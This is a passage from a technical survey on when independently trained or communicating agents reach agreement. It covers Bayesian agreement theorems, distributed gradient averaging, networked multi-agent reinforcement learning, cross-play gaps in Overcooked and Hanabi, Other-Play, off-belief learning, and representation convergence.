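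Exact agreement requires more communication, and in the worst case the agents must exchange everything they know. The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the communication. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power can imitate the exchange so well that no observer could reliably tell the difference. The time this takes does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and that expression equals a billion when $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1. Aaronson says the procedure is not practical.

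The bound also guarantees only that the agents will agree at some point, and they may later disagree again. Bedaywi and colleagues give an example in which the agents agree quickly but take a long time to reach lasting agreement. Alice and Bob each have a number from 1 to 100. The numbers are either equal or adjacent, and each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal one. The agents repeatedly say whether they think the numbers are equal. An agent with a number from 2 to 99 says "different" because the other agent could have either of two adjacent numbers. An agent with 1 or 100 has only one adjacent number and says "equal". If both have 50, both say "different" in the first round. This rules out 1 and 100, so 2 and 99 become the new ends of the range. The range keeps narrowing this way, so they agree on the wrong answer for 49 rounds and both switch to "equal" in the fiftieth.

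If they had each said whether their number was odd or even, two bits would have been enough. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore give an efficient algorithm that designs messages for the task, instead of having the agents report their preferred decisions. The number of bits it needs doesn't depend on how many different observations the agents could make, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest useful conversation.

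### Agents with different models

The agents in these theorems also share a prior and a model of how the data arise. Aumann mentions the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But Aumann also notes that people who respect each other's opinions disagree about probabilities, which may count against this view. A designer can give artificial agents the same prior and model, but agents that learned their models separately may share neither.

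Tsitsiklis and Athans left open the case of different models. In *Consensus in distributed estimation*, Varaiya asks when a team with a common cost but possibly different priors will converge, and whether its members will then agree. In *Further results on the asymptotic agreement problem*, Castañon and Teneketzis (1988) study how likely two decision-makers with different models are to agree eventually, and what changes if they know that their models may differ.

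In the estimation example, the agents can fail to agree if their models differ. Suppose agent 1 believes that the noise in each observation has variance 1, agent 2 believes that it has variance 3, and each assumes that the other uses the same model. If both observe 2, agent 1's estimate is 1 and agent 2's is 0.5. After exchanging estimates, agent 1 infers that agent 2 observed 1 and keeps its estimate at 1. Agent 2 infers that agent 1 observed 4 and raises its estimate to 1.2. Under either model, both agents should now have the same data and give the same estimate, so they can tell from the disagreement that their models differ.

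Agents with different models can also agree by accident. If agent 1 observes 1 and agent 2 observes −2, they start with estimates of 0.5 and −0.5. Agent 1 infers that agent 2 observed −1, agent 2 infers that agent 1 observed 2, and both move to 0. They agree only because both inferences are wrong, but neither has reason to suspect a problem. If they had exchanged their observations instead, they would have ended up with different estimates, about −0.33 for agent 1 and −0.2 for agent 2.

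Agents that know their priors may differ cannot tell whether a colleague's high estimate reflects good evidence or an optimistic prior. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, model repeated communication between people with different priors. If the priors are correlated, communication eventually reveals all private information, and people end up with the beliefs they would have had if they could see one another's priors. If the priors are independent, some private information stays hidden.

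Unlimited shared data may not produce agreement either. If agents know how reliable their signals are in each state of the world, their beliefs usually merge as the signals accumulate. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, show that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about reliability can leave substantial disagreement after infinitely many signals. Suppose two agents want to know whether A or B is true, and both see the same endless series of signals, 60 per cent of which point to A. This could mean that A is true and the signals are right 60 per cent of the time, or that B is true and they are right only 40 per cent of the time. If both agents considered these two levels of reliability equally likely beforehand, the signals don't favour either explanation. An agent that started 80 per cent confident in A stays at 80 per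 cent, and one that started at 20 per cent stays at 20 per cent.

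## Averaging parameters while learning

The agents in the previous section exchanged decisions and inferred the data behind them. Learning systems can share information more directly by exchanging the parameters that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. If agents keep averaging their parameters while they learn, they can approach a single good policy. Engineers use this method to train one model on data spread over many machines. How well it works depends mostly on the shape of the objective.

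### Averaging and gradient steps together

Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar proposed the standard method in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization* (2009). Agent $i$ knows only its own cost function $f_i$, and the agents want to minimise the sum of all their costs. In each round, every agent averages its parameters with its neighbours', as in the linear protocol, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ down the slope of its own cost:

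$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(k) - \alpha \nabla f_i(x_i(k)).$$

Suppose agent 1 has the cost $x^2$ and agent 2 has the cost $3(x-10)^2$, perhaps because they hold different data. Alone, they would settle at 0 and 10. The total cost is lowest at 7.5. If they average their values equally in each round and use a step size of 0.05, they settle at about 6.52 and 7.83. With a step size of 0.005, they settle at about 7.39 and 7.54. A gap remains because each agent's own gradient pulls it away from the average in every round.

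For convex costs, Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, prove a bound on how much the agents lose. If $f^*$ is the lowest possible total cost, then after $k$ rounds the running average of any agent's parameters has a total cost of at most

$$f^* + \frac{A}{\alpha k} + B\alpha,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the network, the steepness of the costs and the starting point. More rounds shrink the first error term, but only a smaller step shrinks the second. The costs must have bounded slopes, and the links that appear within some fixed number of rounds must connect everyone. The weights must also be balanced, so that every agent's cost counts equally in the long run. Agents that can only send rounded numbers make a further error, which shrinks as the rounding gets finer.

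Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010) show in *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks* that, with a suitable step-size rule, the error disappears and the agents converge to the same optimal solution. This happens, for example, when all the agents give one another constant and equal weights.

Averaging matters even for agents with the same cost function, if that function has many optimal solutions. Suppose two agents both minimise $(u+v-1)^2$, so that any pair of numbers adding up to 1 is optimal. An agent that starts at (0, 0) and learns alone ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (1, 0) stays there. If they average their parameters as they learn, both end at the same pair, (0.75, 0.25).

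### An objective with two valleys

The cost function of a neural network is not convex, and may have many separate minima. The simplest example of this kind is the double well

$$f(x) = (x^2-1)^2,$$

which has minima at −1 and 1, both with a cost of 0, and a hill of height 1 between them.

Two agents share this objective and start at −0.4 and 0.6. If they learn alone, they settle in different valleys, at −1 and 1. If they first average their starting values, both begin at 0.1 and settle at 1. If they learn alone and average only at the end, they end up at 0, the top of the hill between them.

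The agents can also pull on each other throughout learning. With a coupling strength $c$, agent 1 follows

$$\dot{x}_1 = -f'(x_1) + c\,(x_2 - x_1),$$

and agent 2 follows the same rule with the roles reversed. A split with the agents at $-a$ and $a$ can persist only if the slope and the coupling cancel, which requires $4a - 4a^3 = 2ca$, or $a^2 = 1 - c/2$. To see whether this split is stable, imagine pushing both agents slightly in the same direction. The coupling doesn't resist, because the distance between them stays the same. Only the curvature of the valley can bring them back, and at $a$ it equals

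$$f''(a) = 12a^2 - 4 = 8 - 6c.$$

This is positive only if $c$ is below 4/3. With $c = 0.4$, the agents that start at −0.4 and 0.6 settle at about −0.89 and 0.89, each with a cost of 0.04. Weak coupling therefore raises both agents' cost slightly without bringing them together. With any coupling above 4/3, they both end at 1.

*Metastability in Interacting Nonlinear Stochastic Differential Equations I* (Berglund, Fernandez and Gentz, 2006) studies the same model for rings of any size. Its results for two agents, converted to the units used here, give the same threshold of 4/3 and show that the agents agree from every starting point once $c$ reaches 2. In a large ring, the coupling needed to guarantee agreement from every starting point grows with the square of the number of agents.

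General theorems for non-convex costs are consistent with this. *On Nonconvex Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Zeng and Yin, 2016) shows that with a small enough fixed step $\alpha$, the agents approach a stationary point (where the slope is zero) of the total cost plus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so smaller steps hold the agents closer together. If the steps shrink over time, the agents come to agree at a stationary point of the original cost. That point could still be bad, such as the top of the hill.

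In *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Swenson, Murray and colleagues (2020) add noise, which moves the agents off such points. Under some technical conditions, the agents agree and approach the set of local minima with probability 1. One condition is that the weight on averaging shrinks more slowly than the gradient step. In the double well, $c$ corresponds to the ratio of the averaging weight to the gradient step, so it eventually grows past any threshold.

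None of these results for non-convex costs guarantees that the agents find the best minimum. Where they end up depends on where they started and on the noise.

Coupling also makes it harder for a group to leave a valley. In the model of Berglund and colleagues, noise occasionally carries a lone agent over the barrier between valleys. A strongly coupled group has to cross together, so the barrier grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier. In simulations in *Synchronization and Noise* (2013), coupling also kept a group from switching between two minima. The group consistently found the better of the two, but the problem had only one dimension.

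### Averaging finished solutions

Suppose one robot has learned to pass an obstacle on the left, by steering at −1, and another on the right, by steering at +1. The average is 0, which would take a robot straight into the obstacle. Averaging the probabilities of the two manoeuvres would be safe here, since a robot that picks a side at random still gets past.

Neural networks can fail in this way even when they behave identically. Let relu(z) equal $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) has two hidden units and computes $x$. Swapping the units changes the list of weights, but the network still computes $x$.

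| | Unit 1, input and output weights | Unit 2, input and output weights | Network computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | $x$ |
| **Units swapped** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | $x$ |
| **Average** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two agents with these networks already have the same policy, and averaging their weights destroys it.

The remedy is to reorder the hidden units of one network to match the other before averaging, which is called permutation alignment. In this example, swapping the units back makes the two lists of weights identical. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so practical methods match units with similar weights or similar responses instead of trying every order. Alignment can only remove differences that come from the ordering, so it would not help the two robots, which behave differently.

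*On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of models as mergeable if some weighted average of their parameters has a loss no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. If the loss is convex, every set of models is mergeable. The swapped networks fail this test if we average them with equal weights, and so do two agents at the bottom of different valleys.

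### How far copies drift

Practical systems avoid much of this difficulty by averaging repeatedly during training. In federated learning, a server sends one model to many devices, each device trains its copy on its own data for a while, and the server averages the copies' weights and sends out the averaged model. The copies start every round with identical weights, so their hidden units are in the same order and have little time to take on different roles.

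The copies still drift apart between averaging steps if their data differ. Suppose the two agents with costs $x^2$ and $3(x-10)^2$ average completely after every $H$ gradient steps of size 0.05. With $H = 1$, the average settles at the correct answer, 7.5. With $H = 10$, the copies drift to about 2.1 and 9.9 before each averaging, and the average settles at about 6.0. As $H$ grows, the settled average approaches 5, the midpoint between what the two agents would have learned alone. If both agents had the same cost function and computed exact gradients, their copies would take the same steps and would not drift apart.

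*A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) analyses such methods by tracking the progress of the average model and the mean squared distance of the copies from it. Zhu and colleagues found that copies can be far apart and still have a good average, so a large distance is not necessarily a problem.

In one of their experiments, 16 agents trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The agents' data covered the categories very unevenly. There was no central server. In each of 300 rounds, an agent had only a 20 per cent chance of averaging its parameters with one random peer, or about 60 exchanges per agent in total. Tested on the full range of data, the individual models did about as badly as models trained without communication. But a single model made by averaging their parameters did much better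 at every stage of training. When the agents had never communicated, the averaged model's accuracy was close to zero.

The models that communicated ended up at different points. According to Zhu and colleagues, these points lay around the rim of a basin, with high loss at the rim and low loss in the middle. This is the reverse of the double well, where both agents have low loss and their average has high loss. Merging the models once at the end of training therefore brought large gains, and in tests with 32 agents it came close to the performance of federated learning. By the paper's formulas, 300 rounds of this scheme need about a tenth of the traffic of averaging all the models in every round.

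The timing of communication also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues allowed full averaging in only one block of rounds, late blocks gave better final models than early ones. Federated learning researchers generally consider frequent communication early in training essential, but they assume a central model.

These results suggest that a little communication can keep networks mergeable long before it makes them behave alike. They are weaker evidence about agents with the same data, because the agents that never communicated also had very different data. The experiment doesn't show how much of their failure to merge came from the different data and how much from independent training.

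### Agreement on values, with separate policies

Members of a team often need different policies, and then averaging all their parameters would be a mistake. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) have the agents agree only on how good the team's actions are. Each agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The goal is to maximise the team's average reward.

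Each agent has an actor, which is its own policy, and a critic, which estimates the long-run value to the team of each joint action. One step of learning works as follows:

- The agent compares its critic's estimate with the reward it has just received and the estimated value of what comes next, and adjusts the critic.
- It changes its policy to favour actions that the critic rates above the agent's usual choices, given what the others did.
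- It averages its critic's parameters with those of its neighbours, and leaves its policy alone.

The critics learn faster than the policies, so their estimates can adjust as behaviour changes. Averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards through the network without any agent revealing its own rewards. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an agent with an accurate critic can calculate how to improve the team's return by changing its own policy, without inferring the other agents' policies.

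The convergence proofs cover critics that are linear in their parameters. Averaging the parameters of such critics gives exactly the average of their estimates, so a problem like the one with swapped units cannot arise.

But agents that agree on values can still be stuck with a poor joint policy. *Team Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cassano, Alghunaim and Sayed, 2019) tested the method on a small game in which a dog and a monkey have to cross a river to reach their food. A bridge appears only when one of them presses a button, so the dog has to press it while the monkey crosses, and the monkey then has to do the same for the dog from the other side. Food is worth 50 points, falling into the river carries a penalty of 100, and every time step and every move carries a small penalty. Both animals staying where they are is a Nash equilibrium, and the agents of Zhang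 and colleagues settled on it.

Cassano and colleagues propose instead that each agent store a policy for the whole team and average it with its neighbours' copies. Each agent then carries out its own part of the common plan. The agents learned the best strategy in the river game, though one game with two agents is a narrow test.

The paper also assumes a unique optimal policy and describes this as no loss of generality, but the assumption is restrictive for a team. In the 3-by-3 game, two agents with identical copies of the team policy would still need a common rule for choosing between "both play 1" and "both play 2".

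*Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Mannor and colleagues, 2019) later extended networked critics to neural networks. The agents again average only their value functions, because each agent's policy is different. The paper proves convergence to a stationary point, the usual weaker guarantee for non-convex problems.

Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, argue that averaging the critics' parameters is not enough if the critics are non-linear or the agents see only part of the state. Their agents also average the targets that the critics learn to predict. A target is a number, the latest reward plus the estimated value of what follows, so averaging it is safe however the network's units are arranged. If one agent's target is 6 and the other's is 0, both critics learn to predict 3. The method did better than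 earlier decentralised methods in benchmark tasks. The agents also average their policies from time to time, which only makes sense if they have the same set of actions.

### Pulling policies towards a common centre

Agents can average their behaviour instead of their parameters. Baheri (2025), in *Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes each agent by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The distance between two agents depends on how much of one agent's visit frequency must be moved, and how far, to match the other's. The barycentre is the pattern of visits with the lowest average distance to all the agents. Each agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for being far from the barycentre.

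The method compares behaviour, so the order of hidden units makes no difference, but the obstacle is still a problem. If the transport cost is the squared distance and one agent passes on the left while the other passes on the right, their barycentre lies halfway between them, on the obstacle. The penalty then pulls the agents towards the obstacle, while the reward pushes them away.

Baheri's theorem states that the largest distance between any two agents shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \alpha\lambda C$ in every round, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $C$ is a constant. The proof gives a factor of $2(1 - \alpha\lambda C)$, which is below 1 only if $\alpha\lambda C$ exceeds one half, so it covers only a strong enough pull. A weak pull may not be enough, since two agents with the same objective stay apart in the double well when the coupling is below 4/3.

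In the experiment, three agents moved to assigned targets in a plane while trying not to collide. In one state, agents that learned independently preferred different actions (right, stay and up), while those trained with the penalty all preferred to go right, with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.60. Baheri reports a roughly twofold improvement in team reward over independent learning. But this was a single small task, and Baheri notes that the method still needs testing on standard benchmarks. Complete agreement wouldn't be desirable when each agent has its own target, and Baheri lowers the penalty during training so that the agents can specialise.

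## What separately trained agents learn from the same reward

The agents in the previous section exchanged parameters, values or policies while they learned. If agents exchange nothing, only training can bring them to the same policy. Researchers test whether it does by measuring cross-play between runs that share the reward, environment and algorithm but use different random seeds.

### The cross-play gap in Overcooked

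Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, made the cooking game Overcooked a harder test of coordination. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and one may know something the other doesn't, such as which recipe to follow. The table gives average scores from ten runs in each of six kitchens for ordinary self-play and Other-Play, a remedy explained below. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, list these scores in a comparison with newer methods.

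| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, partner from another run | Other-Play, own partner | Other-Play, partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 149 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 162 | 62 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 122 | 4 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 121 | −9 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 121 | −3 |
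| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 175 | −11 |

In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, agents trained with ordinary self-play score 172 with their own partners but 36 with partners from other runs (cross-play). In the simple Test-time kitchen, the scores are 145 and −81, so agents from different runs do worse together than two cooks who stand still. The cross-play scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 82 and 99 respectively, which suggests that some pairs happened to be compatible while others failed badly.

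A gap like this can also arise when an agent's partner leads it into a situation it never saw in training, even if the teams' conventions are compatible. Gessler and colleagues show this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal Alice saw, whichever button she pressed. But ten pairs trained by self-play failed with each other's partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

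The same problem explains part of the gap in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything. Two of its five kitchens had almost no gap. Self-play agents earned about 260 and 280 points in them with any partner, which Gessler and colleagues attribute to the fact that few strategies score well there. In the other three kitchens, they retrained the agents from a wider range of starting situations. The gap fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. They conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap. That is true of Forced Coordination, but 60 per cent of the gap remained in Coordination Ring. The extra starting situations also came from games between the ten agents, so independent developers would need access to one another's agents to copy the method.

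In the new kitchens, this kind of retraining helps less. It raises cross-play from 36 to 112 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but only from −81 to −55 in the simple Test-time one, where partners must work out a convention while they play. Most of the remaining gap there probably comes from conventions.

### How a seed becomes a convention

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which such conventions are easy to see. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and guesses the number. The team gains 1 point if he is right and loses 1 point if he is wrong. Either player can also pass, for no reward.

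Twenty-four codes give each number its own signal, and all of them earn a perfect score. If Alice and Bob come from different pairs and their codes are independent random picks from the 24, then on average Bob reads a quarter of the signals correctly and the team loses half a point per round.

The reward does not favour any of the codes, so which one a pair learns depends on chance. At first both players act mostly at random. If Alice happens to send signal A for the number 3 and Bob guesses 3, training makes both choices slightly more likely. The pair then uses this combination more often and earns more reward from it, which strengthens it further.

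Separately trained agents rarely learn from the same data, even in identical environments, because in reinforcement learning each policy generates the experience it learns from. A small random difference at the start leads to different experience, which leads to a larger difference between the policies.

Agents could recover from a mismatch if they learned to adapt. The game lasts 16 rounds, and Bob finds out the true number after each one. If he knows that Alice uses a different signal for each number, he can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the whole code and earn about 13 of the 16 points. But when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with multiple Alices, he tended to settle on one fixed strategy as the number of Alices grew. A set of specialised Bobs, with a separate network to choose among them, did better.

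### Other-Play

Another approach is to train agents that do not need to know which code their partner uses. The method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* starts from a list of the task's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the outcomes and rewards unchanged. Before each training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling from this list. The agents then play and learn as usual, but they can no longer rely on a label meaning the same thing to both of them. The objective is

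$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling.

The only relabelling in the 3-by-3 game swaps actions 1 and 2. A team that always plays action 1 now averages 0, so Other-Play chooses the safe third action.

In the Other-Play paper's example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play teams learn to pull one of the nine, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Agents trained with Other-Play all choose the tenth lever, which no ordinary method for maximising team reward would select.

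Other-Play needs to relabel only the partner. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the return, so relabelling the partner at random gives the same average return as relabelling both players independently. Other-Play therefore maximises the average return of two agents that learned the same strategy but made every arbitrary choice separately.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five card colours. The paper trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three seeds. Ordinary training gave a self-play score of 23.97 and a cross-play score of 2.52. Other-Play raised cross-play to 15.32 and left self-play almost unchanged. An extra training task, in which agents predict whether they can play a card, raised cross-play to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing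 with an agent trained with both, and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play has two technical limits. First, someone has to supply the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but may be hard in less familiar tasks. Second, it cannot prevent arbitrary conventions that do not depend on the labels it shuffles. For example, one Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours leaves this rule unchanged, so a different run could use the same hints to mean the fourth card.

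Other-Play works only if the partner also uses it, so an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets no reward when paired with a self-play agent. The paper acknowledges this and asks which learning rule independent designers should agree on in advance. *ConventionPlay* objects that people do not always converge on the policies Other-Play selects, because their conventions depend on personal context and earlier interactions.

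In OvercookedV2, Other-Play mostly raises negative cross-play scores to near zero. In the simple Test-time kitchen, the cross-play score rises from −81 to −3, but a team trained together still scores 121.

### Off-belief learning

A convention works because one agent reads extra meaning into another's choice of action. If a Hanabi player always gives colour hints about playable cards, "this card is green" comes to mean "play this card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents agents from reading in such meanings. Each agent assumes that a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, chose all past actions, and that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from here on.

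For example, in the signalling game from the section on unique optima, Alice can signal with a light, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game. Bob can guess or decline.

- Bob assumes that Alice acted at random. A random Alice is as likely to turn on the light for a cat as for a dog, so the light tells him nothing. Guessing would earn 0 on average, and he declines for 1 point. If he sees the animal, he guesses correctly and earns 10.
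- Alice assumes that Bob will respond in this way. Using the light leads to 1 point, ending the game also gives 1, and showing the animal gives 10 − 3 = 7, so she shows it.

Any two runs that follow this reasoning reach the same policy. Alice still shows the animal when doing so carries an 8-point penalty, because 10 − 8 = 2 is more than the 1 point she gets for ending the game. Strong entropy regularisation led her to end the game in this case.

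The result depends on assuming random actions in the past but not in the future. If Alice also expected Bob to act at random from now on, she would never give up reward to show him the animal, because he would ignore it.

In general, the new policy is

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau_i) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau_i)/T\right),$$

where $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ is the expected return of action $a$ if $\pi_0$ produced the history $\tau_i$ and everyone follows $\pi_1$ afterwards. Hu and colleagues prove that for any reference policy and any temperature $T$ above zero, there is only one such $\pi_1$. The theorem covers games of limited length in which the players take turns.

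We can see why by working backwards. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on what the reference policy implies about the hidden state, so the formula determines the agent's choice. On the turn before, the value also depends on the last choice, which we already know, and so on back to the start. The meaning of a signal here depends only on $\pi_0$, whereas with entropy regularisation it depends on the policy the agents are learning, so a convention can sustain itself.

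Independent developers who use the same reference policy and temperature should therefore get the same result. Their reference policies can differ as long as each ignores private information, because all such policies give the same beliefs and so lead to the same $\pi_1$.

Giving up conventions lowers scores in self-play. In Hanabi, agents trained with off-belief learning from a random policy score 20.92, about three points less than agents that develop their own conventions. Repeating the procedure recovers some of those points. At the second level, an agent assumes that the first-level policy chose all past actions. If its partner avoids a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason against it. Such inferences are the same in every run, apart from errors in training.

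Those errors can be large. Chirra and colleagues list scores for one version of Yokai, the cooperative card game in which strong entropy regularisation also had trouble. Ordinary training earns 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, Other-Play earns 6.6 and 4.8, and four levels of off-belief learning earn 4.5 and 2.8. Other-Play and off-belief learning both cut the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by about two thirds, but off-belief learning still has a gap of 1.7 points even though the theorem predicts none. It also needs a simulator that can generate imagined continuations of a game, and repeating the procedure takes a lot of computing power. In a harder version of Yokai, in which players have imperfect memory, Other-Play scores 0.

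### Differences in code

Two developers who agree to use Other-Play would still write different programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in implementation add to the differences between seeds. They made 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai and trained each with eight seeds, producing 176 policies. The implementations differed in details such as network type and depth, initial weights, learning-rate schedule and discount factor.

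Wolski and colleagues discarded half of the implementations as incompetent because they scored below 5 in self-play. Among the other 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Differences in code therefore had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the seed.

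This is good news for researchers who test only across seeds, but it doesn't mean the agents all learned the same policy. The cross-play scores tended to form separate clusters, as one would expect if the runs had settled on a few different conventions.

The test was also mild because one group of researchers wrote all 22 versions, so it could not show what happens when two teams read the same description differently, for example by listing different symmetries. It covered one game, one base algorithm and one remedy, Other-Play. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play under ordinary training in Hanabi depended heavily on a single training parameter, so the test's result may not apply to agents trained without Other-Play.

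### Drivers that agree

Separately trained agents are sometimes compatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. They then adapted it to another city, such as Singapore, in a simulator where every car followed a copy of the policy. They repeated the adaptation with five seeds and tested all 25 pairings.

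Cars drove about as successfully among separately trained cars (cross-play) as among copies of themselves (self-play). Across 19 stages of training for the move from Boston to Singapore, the success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. In two other moves between cities, the largest difference was 0.5 points.

The five runs may agree because they all started from the same imitation policy and a penalty kept them close to it. Wang and colleagues give this explanation. On this view, the agents inherited the habits of human drivers, who had already settled on conventions.

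The simulator's maps also specify the most important convention, which side of the road to drive on. Either side works if everyone uses it, so agents on an unmarked road would have to choose. The direction of traffic on the maps was enough to make policies trained in Boston keep left in Singapore, without any recordings of drivers there.

Many journeys also depended little on other cars. Before the policy adapted to Singapore, cars left the road in 36 per cent of test drives there and collided in about 4 per cent. So the policy mostly had to learn about the road, which is the same for every run.

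The habits of other drivers did matter somewhat. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, which could not react, the policy's success rate fell. They suggest that the policy had learned to expect other cars to cooperate when it merged or gave way. If so, the five runs learned compatible expectations. Drivers trained without human data also succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Cross-play between such drivers would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared starting policy and how much from the map.

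Each car in the study earns a reward for reaching its own destination and loses reward when it collides or leaves the road. The cars have the same kind of goal but not a common payoff, so the study does not directly test a shared objective.

### Agents that share their experience

If separately trained agents diverge partly because they collect different data, sharing the data should make them more alike. *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design* (Thomas, Bou and De Fabritiis, 2025) gives some evidence for this. Its agents write molecules as strings of text and earn a reward for similarity to the nearest of two to four target molecules. A group of agents scores well only if together they come close to all the targets. The highest possible score over four tasks is 4.

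Each agent normally keeps a replay buffer, a store of its best molecules that it continues to learn from. One agent scored 1.62, and four independent agents scored 2.31. Four agents sharing a single buffer scored 1.86, so sharing removed about two thirds of the benefit of having extra agents. In a second version of the test, which used a different measure of similarity, the independent agents again scored higher, but by a smaller margin (0.86 against 0.73).

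Thomas and colleagues expected the shared buffer to draw the agents to the same molecules, and the scores are consistent with that expectation. But the evidence is indirect, because the score measures how well the group covers the targets, not how similar its policies are. The agents also kept learning from molecules they generated themselves, so they shared only part of their data.

Agents can also converge without sharing data. In one task, an exact copy of either of two antipsychotic drugs would have earned the full reward, but all 128 independent agents moved towards the same drug. They all started from the same pretrained model, which may have made that drug easier to reach. In another task, two learning algorithms that started from the same model pursued different targets. The reward alone did not determine which solution the agents found in either task.

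### The same data in supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with known answers, so separate runs can use exactly the same data. Even then, they can learn different functions. Suppose a model predicts a number as $u x_1 + v x_2$, and both inputs equal the correct answer in every training example. Any weights with $u + v = 1$ then fit perfectly, as in the earlier example with the cost $(u+v-1)^2$, so one run can end at (0.5, 0.5) and another at (1, 0). The two models agree whenever $x_1 = x_2$, but on a new example with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 1.

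D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification and showed that it occurs in practice. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images but varied much more on altered images, such as pixelated ones. They also found similar problems in medical imaging and language processing.

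Networks can also disagree on ordinary test data. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that image classifiers trained from different random starts had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Snapshots from a single training run were much more alike. Engineers use this by combining the predictions of several networks, whose different mistakes partly cancel out.

These experiments used networks small by current standards, and larger ones may have more in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared model of the world. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes from an input on the way to its output. The paper checked whether inputs close together in one network's representation are also close together in another's. More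 capable language models matched vision models better on this measure, but the highest of these scores was only about 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Later work has both supported and narrowed the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be hard to explain if the two had no common structure. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours.

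Two agents can have the same representations and still learn different policies. In the signalling game, two separately trained Alices could represent every picture the same way but use opposite codes for the light. Their networks would only need to differ in the last step, which maps the representation to an action.

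## When one goal calls for different behaviour

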